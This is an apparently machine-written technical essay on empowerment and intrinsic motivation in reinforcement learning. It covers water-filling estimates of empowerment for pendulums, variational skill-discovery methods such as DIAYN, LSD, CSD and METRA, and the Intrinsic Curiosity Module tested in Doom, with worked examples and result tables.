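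1. Predict the path the system will follow if the agent does nothing. Close to this path, approximate the dynamics by linear equations, so that doubling a small push doubles its effect.
2. Work out how much each push would change each part of the final state. By the chain rule, this is the push's immediate effect multiplied by the factor by which each later time step stretches or shrinks a deviation. The results form a sensitivity matrix F, and the change in the final state is F times the list of pushes.
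3. Take the singular values of F. Singular value decomposition finds patterns of pushes that each move the final state in a separate direction. The singular value ρᵢ is the gain of pattern i, or how far the state moves for one unit of push.
4. Add observation noise with variance N to each direction. Each pattern is now an independent noisy channel.
5. Limit the total power of the actions to P. The power pᵢ of a pattern is the variance of the pushes that use it. Without a limit, the agent could make its pushes so different in size that noise never confused their effects, and the capacity would again be infinite.
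6. Divide the power between the patterns so as to maximise

E = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + ρᵢ²·pᵢ/N)

Both papers print this formula without squaring ρᵢ, but the square is necessary if ρᵢ is a singular value of F, because multiplying a signal by ρ multiplies its variance by ρ².

Water-filling solves the last step. It treats the power as water poured into a tank with an uneven floor, whose height under channel i is N/ρᵢ². The water settles at a common level w, and each channel receives power equal to the depth of water above its floor, w − N/ρᵢ², or none if its floor is above the surface.

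Suppose the singular values are 2 and 1, the noise variance is 1 and the total power is 3. The floors are at 1/4 and 1. The two depths have to add up to 3, so (w − 0.25) + (w − 1) = 3, which gives w = 2.125. The powers are therefore 1.875 and 1.125, and

E = ½·log₂(1 + 4 × 1.875) + ½·log₂(1 + 1 × 1.125) = 1.544 + 0.544 ≈ 2.09 bits

Dividing the power equally would give 2.06 bits, and putting it all into the stronger channel would give 1.85. If the total power were less than 0.75, the optimal allocation would give the weaker channel none.

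Using the matrix F takes far less computation than comparing every sequence of pushes. Tiomkin and colleagues used a half-second horizon with one-millisecond steps, which makes 500 pushes. If each push had five possible strengths, the agent would have 5⁵⁰⁰ sequences to compare. F has 500 columns but only two rows, one for the pendulum's angle and one for its angular velocity, so it has at most two non-zero singular values. The calculated empowerment converged as Tiomkin and colleagues shortened the time steps.

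### Why the pendulum stands up

The singular values are large where small pushes have large effects later. Gravity amplifies a push near the upright position because it pulls the pendulum further in the direction it has started to move, whereas near the hanging position it pulls the pendulum back. If a kick gives a pendulum 1 metre long a speed of 0.1 radians per second at the top, the pendulum moves about 4.2 degrees in half a second and is then moving two and a half times as fast. The same kick at the bottom moves it 1.8 degrees in half a second, by which time it has almost stopped.

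Tiomkin and colleagues limited the motor to 1 newton metre, about a tenth of the torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum when it is horizontal. The agent at first used the motor at full strength, reached the top after about 13 seconds, and then needed only tiny torques to stay there. The same method raised a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint. It raised the double pendulum without the ready-made balancing action that Jung and colleagues had used.

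An agent that looks only half a second ahead can complete a manoeuvre that takes 13 seconds. Salge and colleagues observed that the pendulum's empowerment sometimes falls on the way up, even though the agent always chooses the best next state. An agent in a maze can get stuck at a spot slightly better than its surroundings, but a moving pendulum's momentum carries it through worse states to better ones. Salge and colleagues knew of no general account of which systems allow this short-sighted strategy to succeed.

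Tiomkin and colleagues also define a generalised empowerment with three time settings: how long the agent acts, how long it then waits, and how long it observes the results. In the original measure, the agent acts until the end of the horizon and observes only the final state. If it instead acts only on the first step and observes the whole path that follows, the measure becomes a version of causal entropic forcing, a proposal that agents should maximise the variety of their possible future paths. This version counts only the variety that the agent's first action causes. If the agent acts once and observes a single state in the distant future, the measure is related to Lyapunov exponents, which describe how fast small disturbances grow, but it covers only disturbances that the agent can produce. Agents maximising either variant got the pendulum upright in about 10 seconds.

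This explains the behaviour in terms of the physics and shows how specific it is. An agent of this kind seeks the states most sensitive to its actions. For a pendulum, the most sensitive state happens to be the position people usually want.

### What the noise decides

The observation noise determines how finely the agent can distinguish outcomes, and its size is largely arbitrary. In the worked example, a sensor ten times as precise would reduce the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 and raise empowerment from 2.09 bits to 8.23. The agent could move the system only to the same states as before, but it could tell apart outcomes that used to look the same. Some tasks need that precision, but for others the extra bits are useless controllable variation, like the positions of the detached combination lock.

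A finer sensor can change which state has the highest empowerment, and therefore change behaviour, because it can add more bits to some states than to others. Suppose one state has singular values of 2 and 0.25, and another has 1 and 1. With a power of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the first has 0.79 bits of empowerment and the second has 0.32. If the sensor becomes about 14 times as precise, which reduces the variance to 0.005, the first has 4.86 bits and the second has 5.67. The largest singular value matters most when power is low relative to noise, and the others matter more as power rises.

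Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in the pendulum when they increased the power of the actions. The hanging position became a local maximum of empowerment, and the pendulum stayed there. They suggest that an agent with a strong motor doesn't need to leave the bottom, because it can reach everywhere else by force. But the formula depends only on the ratio of power to noise, so a weak motor with a very precise sensor would produce the same reversal, and their explanation doesn't cover that case.

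Observation noise can't be left out either, even if random forces act on the pendulum. Tiomkin and colleagues (2023) explained in an earlier version of their paper that the dynamics amplify those forces in the same way as the agent's pushes. If these forces were the only noise, the upright position would lose its advantage. For systems without randomness, *C-STEP* (2026), a method for safe navigation, replaces the channel capacity with the logarithm of the volume of states that the agent can reach. That volume doesn't depend on the sensor's precision, but it does depend on the horizon and the limits on the actions.

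The way the noise level and horizon were chosen weakens the claim that the pendulum stands up without anyone specifying a goal. Jung and colleagues report that all action sequences look distinct if the noise is too small, and none do if it is too large. They chose the noise level by trial and error, and for each task they looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect. So although nobody told the agent to balance the pendulum, the experimenters chose the settings with that behavior in mind.

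The linear method also assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the action, so it can't represent randomness that an action triggers, such as the outcome of a die that the agent may choose to roll. Jung and colleagues' estimate can, because it allows each action sequence to have its own spread of outcomes. The linear method can also miss options that appear suddenly. For example, a sufficiently small movement doesn't shift a box that the agent isn't yet touching, so the box adds nothing to F, even if the agent could reach and push it within the horizon.

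### Planning with empowerment

In Tiomkin and colleagues' method, the agent measures empowerment around the path it would follow by doing nothing, then uses a separate rule to choose what to do. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, combine these two steps. Their agent considers many possible plans, calculates the empowerment around the path each would produce, and uses the results to improve its plan. It carries out the first action and then plans again. This approach also makes it easy to add a reward for a task.

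They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper that had fallen to the ground. With no instruction to get up, it rose into a crouch and stayed there, because the crouch gave it more control than standing straight. The older method did not achieve this. They also tested four algorithms for searching through plans on a pendulum task with a sparse reward, given only when the pendulum was within 0.1 radians of upright. The table gives the share of time the pendulum spent in this range after the initial swing-up, from the worst algorithm to the best.

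| System | Empowerment alone | Empowerment and sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 23–59% | 78–100% |
| Pole on a cart | 22–81% | 60–100% |
| Double pendulum | 0–3% | 0–86% |

With the sparse reward alone, every algorithm failed on all three systems. Empowerment evidently led the agents to the region where the reward could start to guide them. But the upright target was also a state of high empowerment, so the results don't show whether empowerment would help with a target elsewhere. Empowerment alone was unreliable, especially on the double pendulum. Chung and colleagues found their method very sensitive to the horizon, and a longer horizon did not always improve the results.

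### Several agents at once

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies the linear calculation to agents that affect one another. Each agent treats the effects of the others' actions as extra noise on its own channel and finds its best division of power by water-filling. Because this changes the noise for the others, the agents take turns recalculating until none can gain by changing only its own division. Each then chooses the action that most increases its own empowerment.

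In the first experiment, an elastic tendon connected the tips of two pendulums. Each had its own motor and sensed only its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to reach the top and hold the other down. When the motors were similarly strong, both pendulums could stand up together, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. In another version, one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other agent could then reach the top in many cases where its own motor would have been too weak.

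The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, they soon shared a single heading, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a third version, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of one leader. They aligned with one another, while the leader moved the opposite way.

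The leader's behaviour probably has the same cause as the pendulum's. When an agent that shares its neighbours' heading turns, they pull it back into line, as gravity pulls back a hanging pendulum. If the agent is heading directly against them, a small turn to either side can grow.

The streams depend on what the agents sense, which here was only their own heading. In earlier work by other researchers, agents with simple vision tried to keep as many different future views available as possible, and formed a cohesive flock with a shared heading. That model also differed in its actions and method of calculation, so it's unclear how much of the contrast came from the sensors.

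## Learning skills that a classifier can tell apart

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires the probability of every outcome of every action sequence, and the linear approximation requires equations of motion. An agent that sees its world through a camera usually has neither. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, so the agent could never list all the outcomes.

Mutual information is symmetric, however, so the agent can also measure it by how well an outcome reveals which action led to it, which is usually easier. As Belikov points out, an agent in the middle of a grid can move to any of four neighbouring cells, but only one action can have brought it to the cell it reaches.

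### A bound that needs only a classifier

Suppose an agent has several skills, each of which is a policy selected by a code z. It draws a code with probability p(z), follows the corresponding policy and reaches a state s. The mutual information between code and state is

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(Z) + E[log p(z|s)]

where E stands for the average over many trials, and p(z|s) is the true probability that the agent was using code z, given that it reached s. The agent doesn't know p(z|s), but it can train a classifier q(z|s), a neural network that receives the state and gives a probability for each code. Since log p = log q + log(p/q),

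I(Z;S) = H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)] + E[log(p(z|s)/q(z|s))]

The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree. Dropping it leaves the variational lower bound:

I(Z;S) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)]

The coin on the bumped table ends up the wrong way one time in ten. The agent chooses heads or tails with equal probability, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the classifier assigns a 90 per cent probability to the agent having chosen the side showing, its probabilities are correct and the bound equals the true mutual information of 0.53 bits. If it is overconfident and assigns 99 per cent, the bound falls to 0.32 bits. If it assigns 50 per cent whatever the coin shows, the bound is 0. A poor classifier can make the agent's control look smaller than it is, but on average it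 can't make it look larger.

To train on the bound, the agent turns it into a reward:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely skills, the reward r is 2 bits if the classifier gives the right code a probability of 1, zero if it gives 1/4, and negative if it gives less. The agent picks a code, acts, and uses reinforcement learning to reach high-reward states more often under that code. The classifier trains on the same states, with the codes as labels. The agent collects its samples by acting, so nobody has to supply outcome probabilities.

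### From action sequences to skills

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used this bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov derived earlier, to estimate empowerment from images. The channel's input is a sequence of five actions, fixed in advance, and its output is the final state, which a neural network extracts from the image. The classifier receives the first and last images and infers the actions one after another. Since empowerment is a maximum over the probabilities of the action sequences, the agent learns those probabilities too. Computation grows linearly with the number of steps, not exponentially.

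In worlds with at most 400 states, Mohamed and Rezende could compare their estimates of empowerment with exact values. The estimates and exact values peaked in the same places, and in a two-room world their correlation was 1.00. The agent chose whichever action led to the highest expected empowerment. In a maze that was filling with lava, it saved itself by building a wall across the entrance to a corridor. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door.

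Like the original measure, this one does not let the agent adjust its actions to what it observes along the way. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced fixed action sequences with skills that do. The channel's input is the choice of skill, and its output is the observation when the skill ends. The paper compared the two approaches in a grid of four rooms, 25 cells on a side, where a random push followed every step. An agent that fixed 25 actions in advance could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states, compared with 45.9 for an agent whose skills responded to the pushes.

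Ignoring feedback can also make empowerment peak in the wrong place. In another of their grids, the safe moves alternated from cell to cell like the colours of a chessboard, moves sometimes failed, and a wrong move sent the agent to a trap. An agent that ignored feedback soon lost track of which colour it was on, so its empowerment was highest in a narrow corridor beside the chessboard. An agent that used feedback could cross the chessboard safely, and it learned skills that ended in many different parts of it.

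Gregor and colleagues found the method hard to train with neural networks. They had to keep the reward fixed while the policy learned, then keep the policy fixed while they updated the reward. When the codes were continuous, only some runs succeeded. The reward also discourages exploration. The classifier is likely to guess wrong in an unfamiliar place, so the agent gets little reward there, even if it could eventually learn a new skill. Curiosity based on prediction error encourages exploration instead.

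Their second algorithm has no explicit codes. One network chooses the actions, and another, which also receives the final observation, infers each action. In a 6-by-6 grid with three pushable blocks, this agent learned to reach the equivalent of about 1,200 different states in 15 steps. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that the second algorithm's reward is biased in worlds with randomness, which can seriously reduce the empowerment the agent achieves.

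Gregor and colleagues also tested the second algorithm against noise. Adding two objects that moved at random around the four rooms, a form of ambient noise, did not change the agent's empowerment. In another test, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, but the image of the new digit came at random from a large collection. With ten actions, the agent reached the equivalent of 99.5 states, close to the 100 possible pairs of digits, although the collection allowed 3.6 billion pairs of images. The variation in handwriting is action-triggered noise, and it does not increase empowerment because it contains no information about what the agent chose.

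### Simulated robots

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied the idea to simulated robots. In their method, DIAYN, the input is a skill code and the output is every state the agent visits, not just the last, so the agent receives a reward at each step. They also gave all codes a fixed, equal probability. Gregor and colleagues' first algorithm could learn these probabilities and choose successful skills more often. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried this, the agent soon used only a handful of skills, because it didn't practise the others enough to improve them.

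When all codes are equally likely, the −log p(z) term in the reward is a constant, but without it the reward could never be positive, and an agent could do best by ending the episode as quickly as possible.

DIAYN's full objective has a further term:

H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

The last term is the entropy of the actions within each skill, which Eysenbach and colleagues weighted by 0.1. It encourages each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. If two skills visit nearby states, a random action can easily lead from one skill's states to the other's, where the classifier may misidentify the skill. The term therefore tends to push skills apart.

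With no task reward, a simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A four-legged robot called the ant learned to jump and to walk in curves, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a controller to choose among the finished skills. It learned to take the cheetah over hurdles and the ant through five waypoints, tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly. The ant did better still when the researchers limited the classifier's input to the robot's centre of mass, as a hint about which differences mattered.

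### Having options and using them

DIAYN trains an agent to do distinguishable things from wherever it starts, but does not reward it for finding a better starting point. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A robot that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the top, where it could take many routes, and stays there. A robot that maximises effective empowerment descends by a different route for each code.

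For a set of skills π and a starting state s₀, they define

E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀)

E_pot(s₀) = max over π of E_eff(π, s₀)

Here all codes are equally likely, and S₊ is the state at a random future time. The discount factor determines how far ahead that time tends to be. Effective empowerment describes what a particular set of skills achieves. Potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve from a given state, and it extends the original channel capacity to skills that use feedback.

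Any set of skills gives a lower bound on the potential empowerment of its starting state, but to move to a better state, an agent must compare many states. The comparison is harder because, as Gregor and colleagues noted, the agent should look for states where it will have the most control once it has learned how to use them, which may not be the states where its present skills work best. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous worlds. Skill-learning methods such as DIAYN maximise effective empowerment instead. Mohamed and Rezende's agent moved towards states with high estimated empowerment, but in simpler worlds and with action sequences.

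In grids small enough for exact calculation, Ji and colleagues' potential-empowerment agent walked to the middle of an open room. When a key opened more areas, the agent fetched it before going to the middle. They also studied a grid divided by a wall with a narrow door. With a short horizon, empowerment was high both at the door and in the middle of each side. With a longer horizon, it was highest around the door, where the agent can quickly reach very different places depending on which way it goes.

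They explain these results with a theorem, which they also connect to an agent's ability to adapt to new rewards. The theorem concerns all the probability distributions over future states that the agent could produce from s₀. The potential empowerment of s₀ equals the largest KL divergence between these distributions and a central one, chosen to make that largest divergence as small as possible. A highly empowered state is therefore central in a precise sense that depends on how distinguishable its possible futures are, rather than how far apart they lie.

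### A millimetre is enough

The same indifference to distance causes the main weakness of skill learning. If the classifier can identify each of four skills with certainty, the agent earns 2 bits, whether the skills end in four different rooms or a millimetre apart. In general, I(f(S);Z) = I(S;Z) for any reversible transformation f, so shrinking every distance a millionfold does not change the mutual information. Ji and colleagues prove that, for any number of distinct skills and any region, however small, there is a continuous world in which all the skills lead to states within that region. Mutual information can therefore grow without limit even when all the outcomes are practically the same.

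In the pendulum calculations, observation noise limited how close together outcomes could usefully be. A classifier that receives exact joint angles from a simulator has no such limit, so it can tell skills apart by small differences in posture, which are much easier to learn than running.

Eysenbach and colleagues warned that distinguishable skills need not be very different, and relied partly on random actions to keep them apart, which was often not enough. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained DIAYN on the ant using codes made of two continuous numbers. The ant stayed in place and adopted different postures. DADS, a related method that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill, produced the same result. After training with either method, both the ant and the half-cheetah ended closer to their starting state,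 on average, than they did under a random policy. Training made the robots less active because holding a pose makes the final state more predictable and the code easier to infer.

This seems to conflict with the running and flipping that Eysenbach and colleagues reported. The continuous codes may explain part of the difference, but Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) used 16 discrete skills in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* and again found that DIAYN and DADS produced only poses in these two robots. Both later studies were promoting rival methods, so their results call for some caution. However, the 2022 study did search for good learning settings for each method, and its hurdle test is particularly informative because the longer DIAYN and DADS had trained their skills, the worse those skills were for jumping hurdles.

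### Making distance count

Seohong Park was the first author of both studies and of a third, and each proposed a different way to take distance into account. The 2022 method, LSD, starts from the variational bound. A network φ turns each state into a point in the same space as the codes, and the classifier is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the displacement φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) between the first and last states. Apart from a constant, the bound is then the average of

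(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²

The product with z rewards the agent for moving in the direction of its code, while the squared term penalises long displacements. LSD drops the penalty. By itself, this would allow φ to magnify tiny movements without limit, so LSD adds a Lipschitz constraint:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The reward for each step is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

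Over an episode, these rewards add up to the total displacement in the direction of z. Suppose the code has length 1 and the state is a position in metres. Skills that move the agent a millimetre can then earn at most 0.001, while skills that move it five metres can earn up to 5.

With LSD, the ant travelled far from its starting point in almost every direction. On both the ant and a humanoid robot, LSD covered more ground than six earlier methods, including versions whose classifier used only the robot's position. The agent can also head for a goal without further training by choosing the code that points from φ(s) to φ(goal). Park and colleagues tested this on a simple plane, starting training episodes within 10 units of the centre along each axis. With goals up to 80 units away along each axis, the LSD agent reached 92 per cent of them and the DIAYN agent 5 per cent.

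LSD assumes that the numerical distance between two states is a good measure of how much they differ. The result depends on how a designer scales the variables, since there is no natural way to compare a metre with a radian. Park and colleagues divided each variable by its usual variation under a random policy. The assumption is much less reliable for camera images, because a change of lighting can alter more pixels than a walk across a room.

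Numerical distance also gives a robot's own arm the same importance as an object on the table. Moving the arm is easier, so LSD's agents varied the arm's position and ignored the object, unless the researchers restricted φ to the object. The 2023 method, CSD, replaces ‖x − y‖ with a distance that is larger for changes the agent can't yet easily produce. Apart from constants, it is the surprisal of a transition under the agent's current skills:

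d(s, s′) = −log p(s′|s)

Park and colleagues model these transitions with a bell curve. For a single variable that stays the same on average, the distance is then (change/σ)², where σ is its usual variation per step. If σ is 1 centimetre for the gripper and 0.1 centimetres for an object, moving 2 centimetres gives a distance of 4 for the gripper and 400 for the object. As the agent learns to push the object, σ rises and the distance falls, so other changes become relatively more valuable.

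In a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave or lifting a kettle, CSD's skills completed 10 on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS. A task counted as completed if at least one of 50 trials achieved it, so these counts measure the range of the skills more than their reliability. During training, CSD's distance for the sliding cabinet fell once the agent could open it, and the agent then learned to use the kettle and the microwave.

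CSD assumes that changes matter more if they are hard to produce, which would include turning a stiff combination lock that isn't attached to anything. It uses surprisal but doesn't reward noise, as surprisal-based methods usually do. Surprisal only limits how much a change can count, and the change must also point in the direction of the code. Falling rain is unrelated to the code, so its contributions cancel on average. An agent can be rewarded for deciding to roll a die, but not for the number that comes up.

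### Distance in time

The third method, METRA, measures distance by the smallest number of steps from one state to another. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, kept LSD's reward but changed the constraint to

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart

METRA's objective comes from changing the measure of dependence between states and codes. Mutual information is the KL divergence between p(s,z), the joint distribution of states and codes, and p(s)p(z), the distribution they would have if they were independent. METRA instead uses the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves, so the distance is larger when the outcomes are farther apart.

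The representation φ has few dimensions, only two for the ant, so it must leave out most of the state. The constraint favours position over posture because a robot can reverse a change of posture in a few steps but needs many to cross a floor. METRA can therefore ignore most of the combinations of joint angles that a novelty-seeking agent spends its time exploring.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned varied ways for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move around using 64-by-64-pixel camera images. The researchers had coloured the floor so that the agent could infer its position, which made the task easier, but they tested the other methods on the same floor. METRA also did best in all five tests of reaching a goal, without further training on those goals.

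One weakness is that φ's distances are the same in both directions, even when travel times differ. If it takes 10 steps to descend a hill and 100 to climb it, the constraint allows a distance of at most 10 between top and bottom. Park and colleagues also assumed that the rules of the environment don't change and that the agent can observe the full state.

Measuring distance in time limits the reward for some useless controllable variation. If each step turns one dial of a four-dial lock by one place, the agent can get from any of the lock's 10,000 positions to any other in at most 20 steps, so a long corridor offers a larger reward. A television with a number pad offers even less distance, because the agent can reach any channel with a few key presses. However, a counter that is connected to nothing else, and that the agent can wind up and down indefinitely, offers as much distance as an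 endless corridor.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods often add outside knowledge about which differences matter. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses large pretrained models to bring in human preferences. It builds on work that includes LGSD, a 2024 method that turns states into text descriptions and measures the distance between the descriptions' meanings. The outside assumptions of these distance-based methods are easiest to compare side by side:

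| Method | Distance that limits the reward | Differences that count most |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | Numerical distance between states | Large changes in the chosen variables |
| CSD | Surprisal under current skills | Changes the agent rarely produces |
| METRA | Smallest number of steps | States that take a long time to reach |
| LGSD | Distance between text descriptions | Changes that alter the description's meaning |

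*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains each skill to control particular state variables while changing the others as little as possible, and can be combined with methods like LSD. It could leave out the dials of a useless lock, but only if someone had already separated the dials from the rest of the state and chosen to exclude them. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds in the symmetries of the agent's world. If two situations are mirror images, for instance, a skill learned in one should carry over to the other.

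Maximising distance has a cost of its own. LSD and METRA reward the agent for going as far as possible, so they have little use for slow movements. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) includes an alternative to METRA's reward:

r = 1 / (1 + σ·‖φ(s′) − φ(s) − z‖²)

The constant σ sets how strict the reward is. The reward is highest when the agent's displacement in one step matches the code in length as well as direction, so a short code can represent a slow movement.

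Repetitive movement is harder for METRA to reward. If a robot waves its arm and returns to its original posture, then φ(s_T) = φ(s₀), and METRA's total reward is zero. Even walking is repetitive if the state describes only the robot's posture and not its place in the room. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), which uses example movements to guide the skills, ran into this problem when it tried METRA as its basis, and its main method uses DIAYN. A mutual information objective can reward waving, because a classifier can distinguish a waving robot from a still one even if both stay in place.

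DIAYN samples every skill with equal probability, which prevents a few successful skills from crowding out the rest. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) argues that this uniform sampling ignores how the skills relate to what the policy has learned so far.

The contrast between mutual information and distance may be less sharp than the formulas suggest. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes work by Zheng and colleagues, who reanalysed METRA as a form of mutual-information skill learning. They linked the way METRA learns φ to contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and used this analysis to develop a new method, Contrastive Successor Features. Both methods learn skills first and then train a controller to use them. Wayfarer, the agent in the Atari paper, learns skills and trains its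 controller at the same time. Its choices in pursuing the task determine the experience from which it learns new skills, so the task influences which differences it learns to control.

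## The Intrinsic Curiosity Module and its inverse model

A skill-learning agent earns reward when a classifier can tell from the state which skill it was using, and curiosity can use a similar prediction. If a network can predict which action was taken between two successive observations, it must have detected something that the action changed, and it can ignore the rest. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) based a curiosity reward on this idea in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* and called it the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM. ICM still rewards the agent for finding surprises, but only surprises in the features that the network learns by predicting actions.

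Pathak and colleagues' motivating example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. An agent that predicts pixels would keep earning reward from watching the leaves, as it would from Schmidhuber's screen of white noise, although they make no difference to it. Schmidhuber had proposed measuring learning progress as the remedy, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do this, so they changed what the agent predicts.

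They sort everything that can alter the agent's observations into three classes:

- things the agent controls
- things it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle that someone else is driving
- things it doesn't control and that don't affect it, such as the leaves.

Good features for curiosity, they argue, should describe everything the agent controls and also the vehicle, but not the leaves.

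### From two images to a reward

The module contains three networks, which learn while the agent acts.

1. The encoder φ turns a state s into a list of features φ(s). In the experiments, a state consisted of four greyscale images of 42 by 42 pixels, the current one and the three before it. The encoder reduced these 7,056 values to 288.
2. The inverse model receives φ(s) and φ(s′), the features before and after an action, and gives a probability for each possible action. Its loss L_I is −log of the probability it gave to the action the agent really took. With four actions, a blind guess costs 2 bits and a confident correct one costs almost nothing. Training on this loss adjusts the encoder as well as the inverse model, and so produces inverse-dynamics features.
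3. The forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). Its loss is L_F = ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².
4. The agent's reward is the same error multiplied by a constant η:

r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

5. The networks train together to minimise (1 − β)·L_I + β·L_F, with β = 0.2, while the policy learns to maximise the sum of the intrinsic reward and any task reward.

The policy has its own network, which takes the images, rather than φ(s), as input. The features therefore limit what the agent can be curious about without limiting the information available to its policy.

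The position of a leaf doesn't help predict whether the agent stepped left or right, so the inverse loss doesn't reward the encoder for using any of its 288 numbers to represent leaves. Features that do help with the prediction tend to displace those that don't. If the agent picks its actions at random, lowering the inverse loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the action and the next features, given the current ones. ICM uses this kind of mutual information to learn features, whereas empowerment uses it to rank states.

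### Who removes the noise?

Pathak and colleagues note that the encoder has no "incentive" to represent what the agent can't influence, but it isn't penalized for doing so either. An encoder that starts with random weights passes on some information about everything in its input. The missing incentive therefore isn't enough to establish their conclusion that the agent will get no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states.

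Suppose the encoder outputs only two numbers, the agent's position and c·v. Here v is a speck on the screen that is +1 or −1 with equal probability at each step, and c is the weight the encoder gives it. The inverse loss doesn't depend on c, because the speck doesn't affect how well the inverse model can predict the action. The forward model's best prediction for the speck is 0, which is off by c every time, so the agent receives a reward of ηc²/2 per step indefinitely.

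The forward loss, however, does depend on c, through the term c²/2. If it also trains the encoder, as in the formula for joint training, it pushes c towards zero. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) explains that, in a recent model with the same two losses, encoding a randomly moving distractor would raise the forward loss without lowering the inverse loss. The forward loss therefore removes unpredictable features, while the inverse loss preserves features that reveal the action.

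At least one version of ICM works differently. In the published code for Burda and colleagues' 2018 study, two commands in *dynamics.py*, the file that defines the forward model, stop the forward loss from changing the encoder. Nothing in that version lowers c, and the only protection against noise is the competition among features for space.

### The vehicle can drop out too

As with the leaves, the inverse loss gives the encoder little reason to represent the vehicle. The inverse model can infer whether the agent steered left or right by comparing the agent's position in the road before and after. Information about the vehicle becomes useful only when it hits the agent, because the inverse model then has to distinguish movement caused by the collision from movement caused by the action. Before the collision, when knowing about the vehicle would matter most, the inverse loss gives no reason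 to represent it. The forward loss may give one if it also trains the encoder, because information about an approaching vehicle makes the agent's position after a collision easier to predict. But the forward model then has to predict the vehicle as well, and errors in those predictions raise the forward loss, so the encoder may still drop the vehicle from the features.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, prove that features can preserve all the available information about the agent's actions and still be insufficient for the best policy, because the reward may depend on things outside the agent's control. A self-driving car, for instance, needs to know the colour of the traffic light. Requiring the features to predict the current reward as well doesn't fix the problem. Rakelly and colleagues also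 prove that features which preserve as much as possible of what is predictable are sufficient for any task, but those features would also include predictable details that a task may not need, such as the timetable of every passing train.

The loss is less serious for ICM itself, because the vehicle still appears in the images the policy receives. At worst, the agent won't earn curiosity reward for learning how vehicles behave.

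The module also treats the rain, the die and the combination lock differently. Rain is ambient noise, which the two losses together should mostly remove from the features. The lock's dials stay in the features because they show exactly what the agent did, but the agent soon learns to predict them, so they stop producing a reward. Under empowerment, by contrast, the lock keeps its value. The die is a harder case. To tell a roll from standing still, the inverse model has to detect that the face has changed, and the simplest way to do that is to keep the face in the features. The forward model then can't predict the face, so each roll produces a reward. Burda and colleagues later confirmed this weakness with a television whose channel the agent could change.

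### Doom with a noisy screen

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a map from the shooter game *Doom* with nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent could move forwards, left or right, or do nothing, and earned one point if it found a vest within 2,100 steps. They varied the difficulty by changing where the agent started. In the "dense" setting, it started at one of 17 places, some of them near the vest. In the "sparse" setting, it always started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse" setting, 350 steps.

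Pathak and colleagues compared three agents that shared a standard learning algorithm, A3C. One had only the task reward, one had ICM, and one had a curiosity reward for errors in predicting pixels, with no inverse model. In the sparse setting, the agent without curiosity failed, while the other two learned about equally fast. In the very sparse setting, 66 per cent of the ICM runs reached a perfect score, and neither of the other agents ever succeeded. They ran each algorithm three times, so 66 per cent presumably means two runs out of three. This shows that ICM can solve the problem, but provides little evidence of how often it will.

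In the sparse setting they also compared ICM with VIME, an earlier method that rewards an estimate of information gain:

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, task reward only | 0% | 0% |
| TRPO, task reward only | 26.0% | 0% |
| TRPO with VIME | 46.1% | 27.1% |
| A3C with ICM | 100% | 100% |

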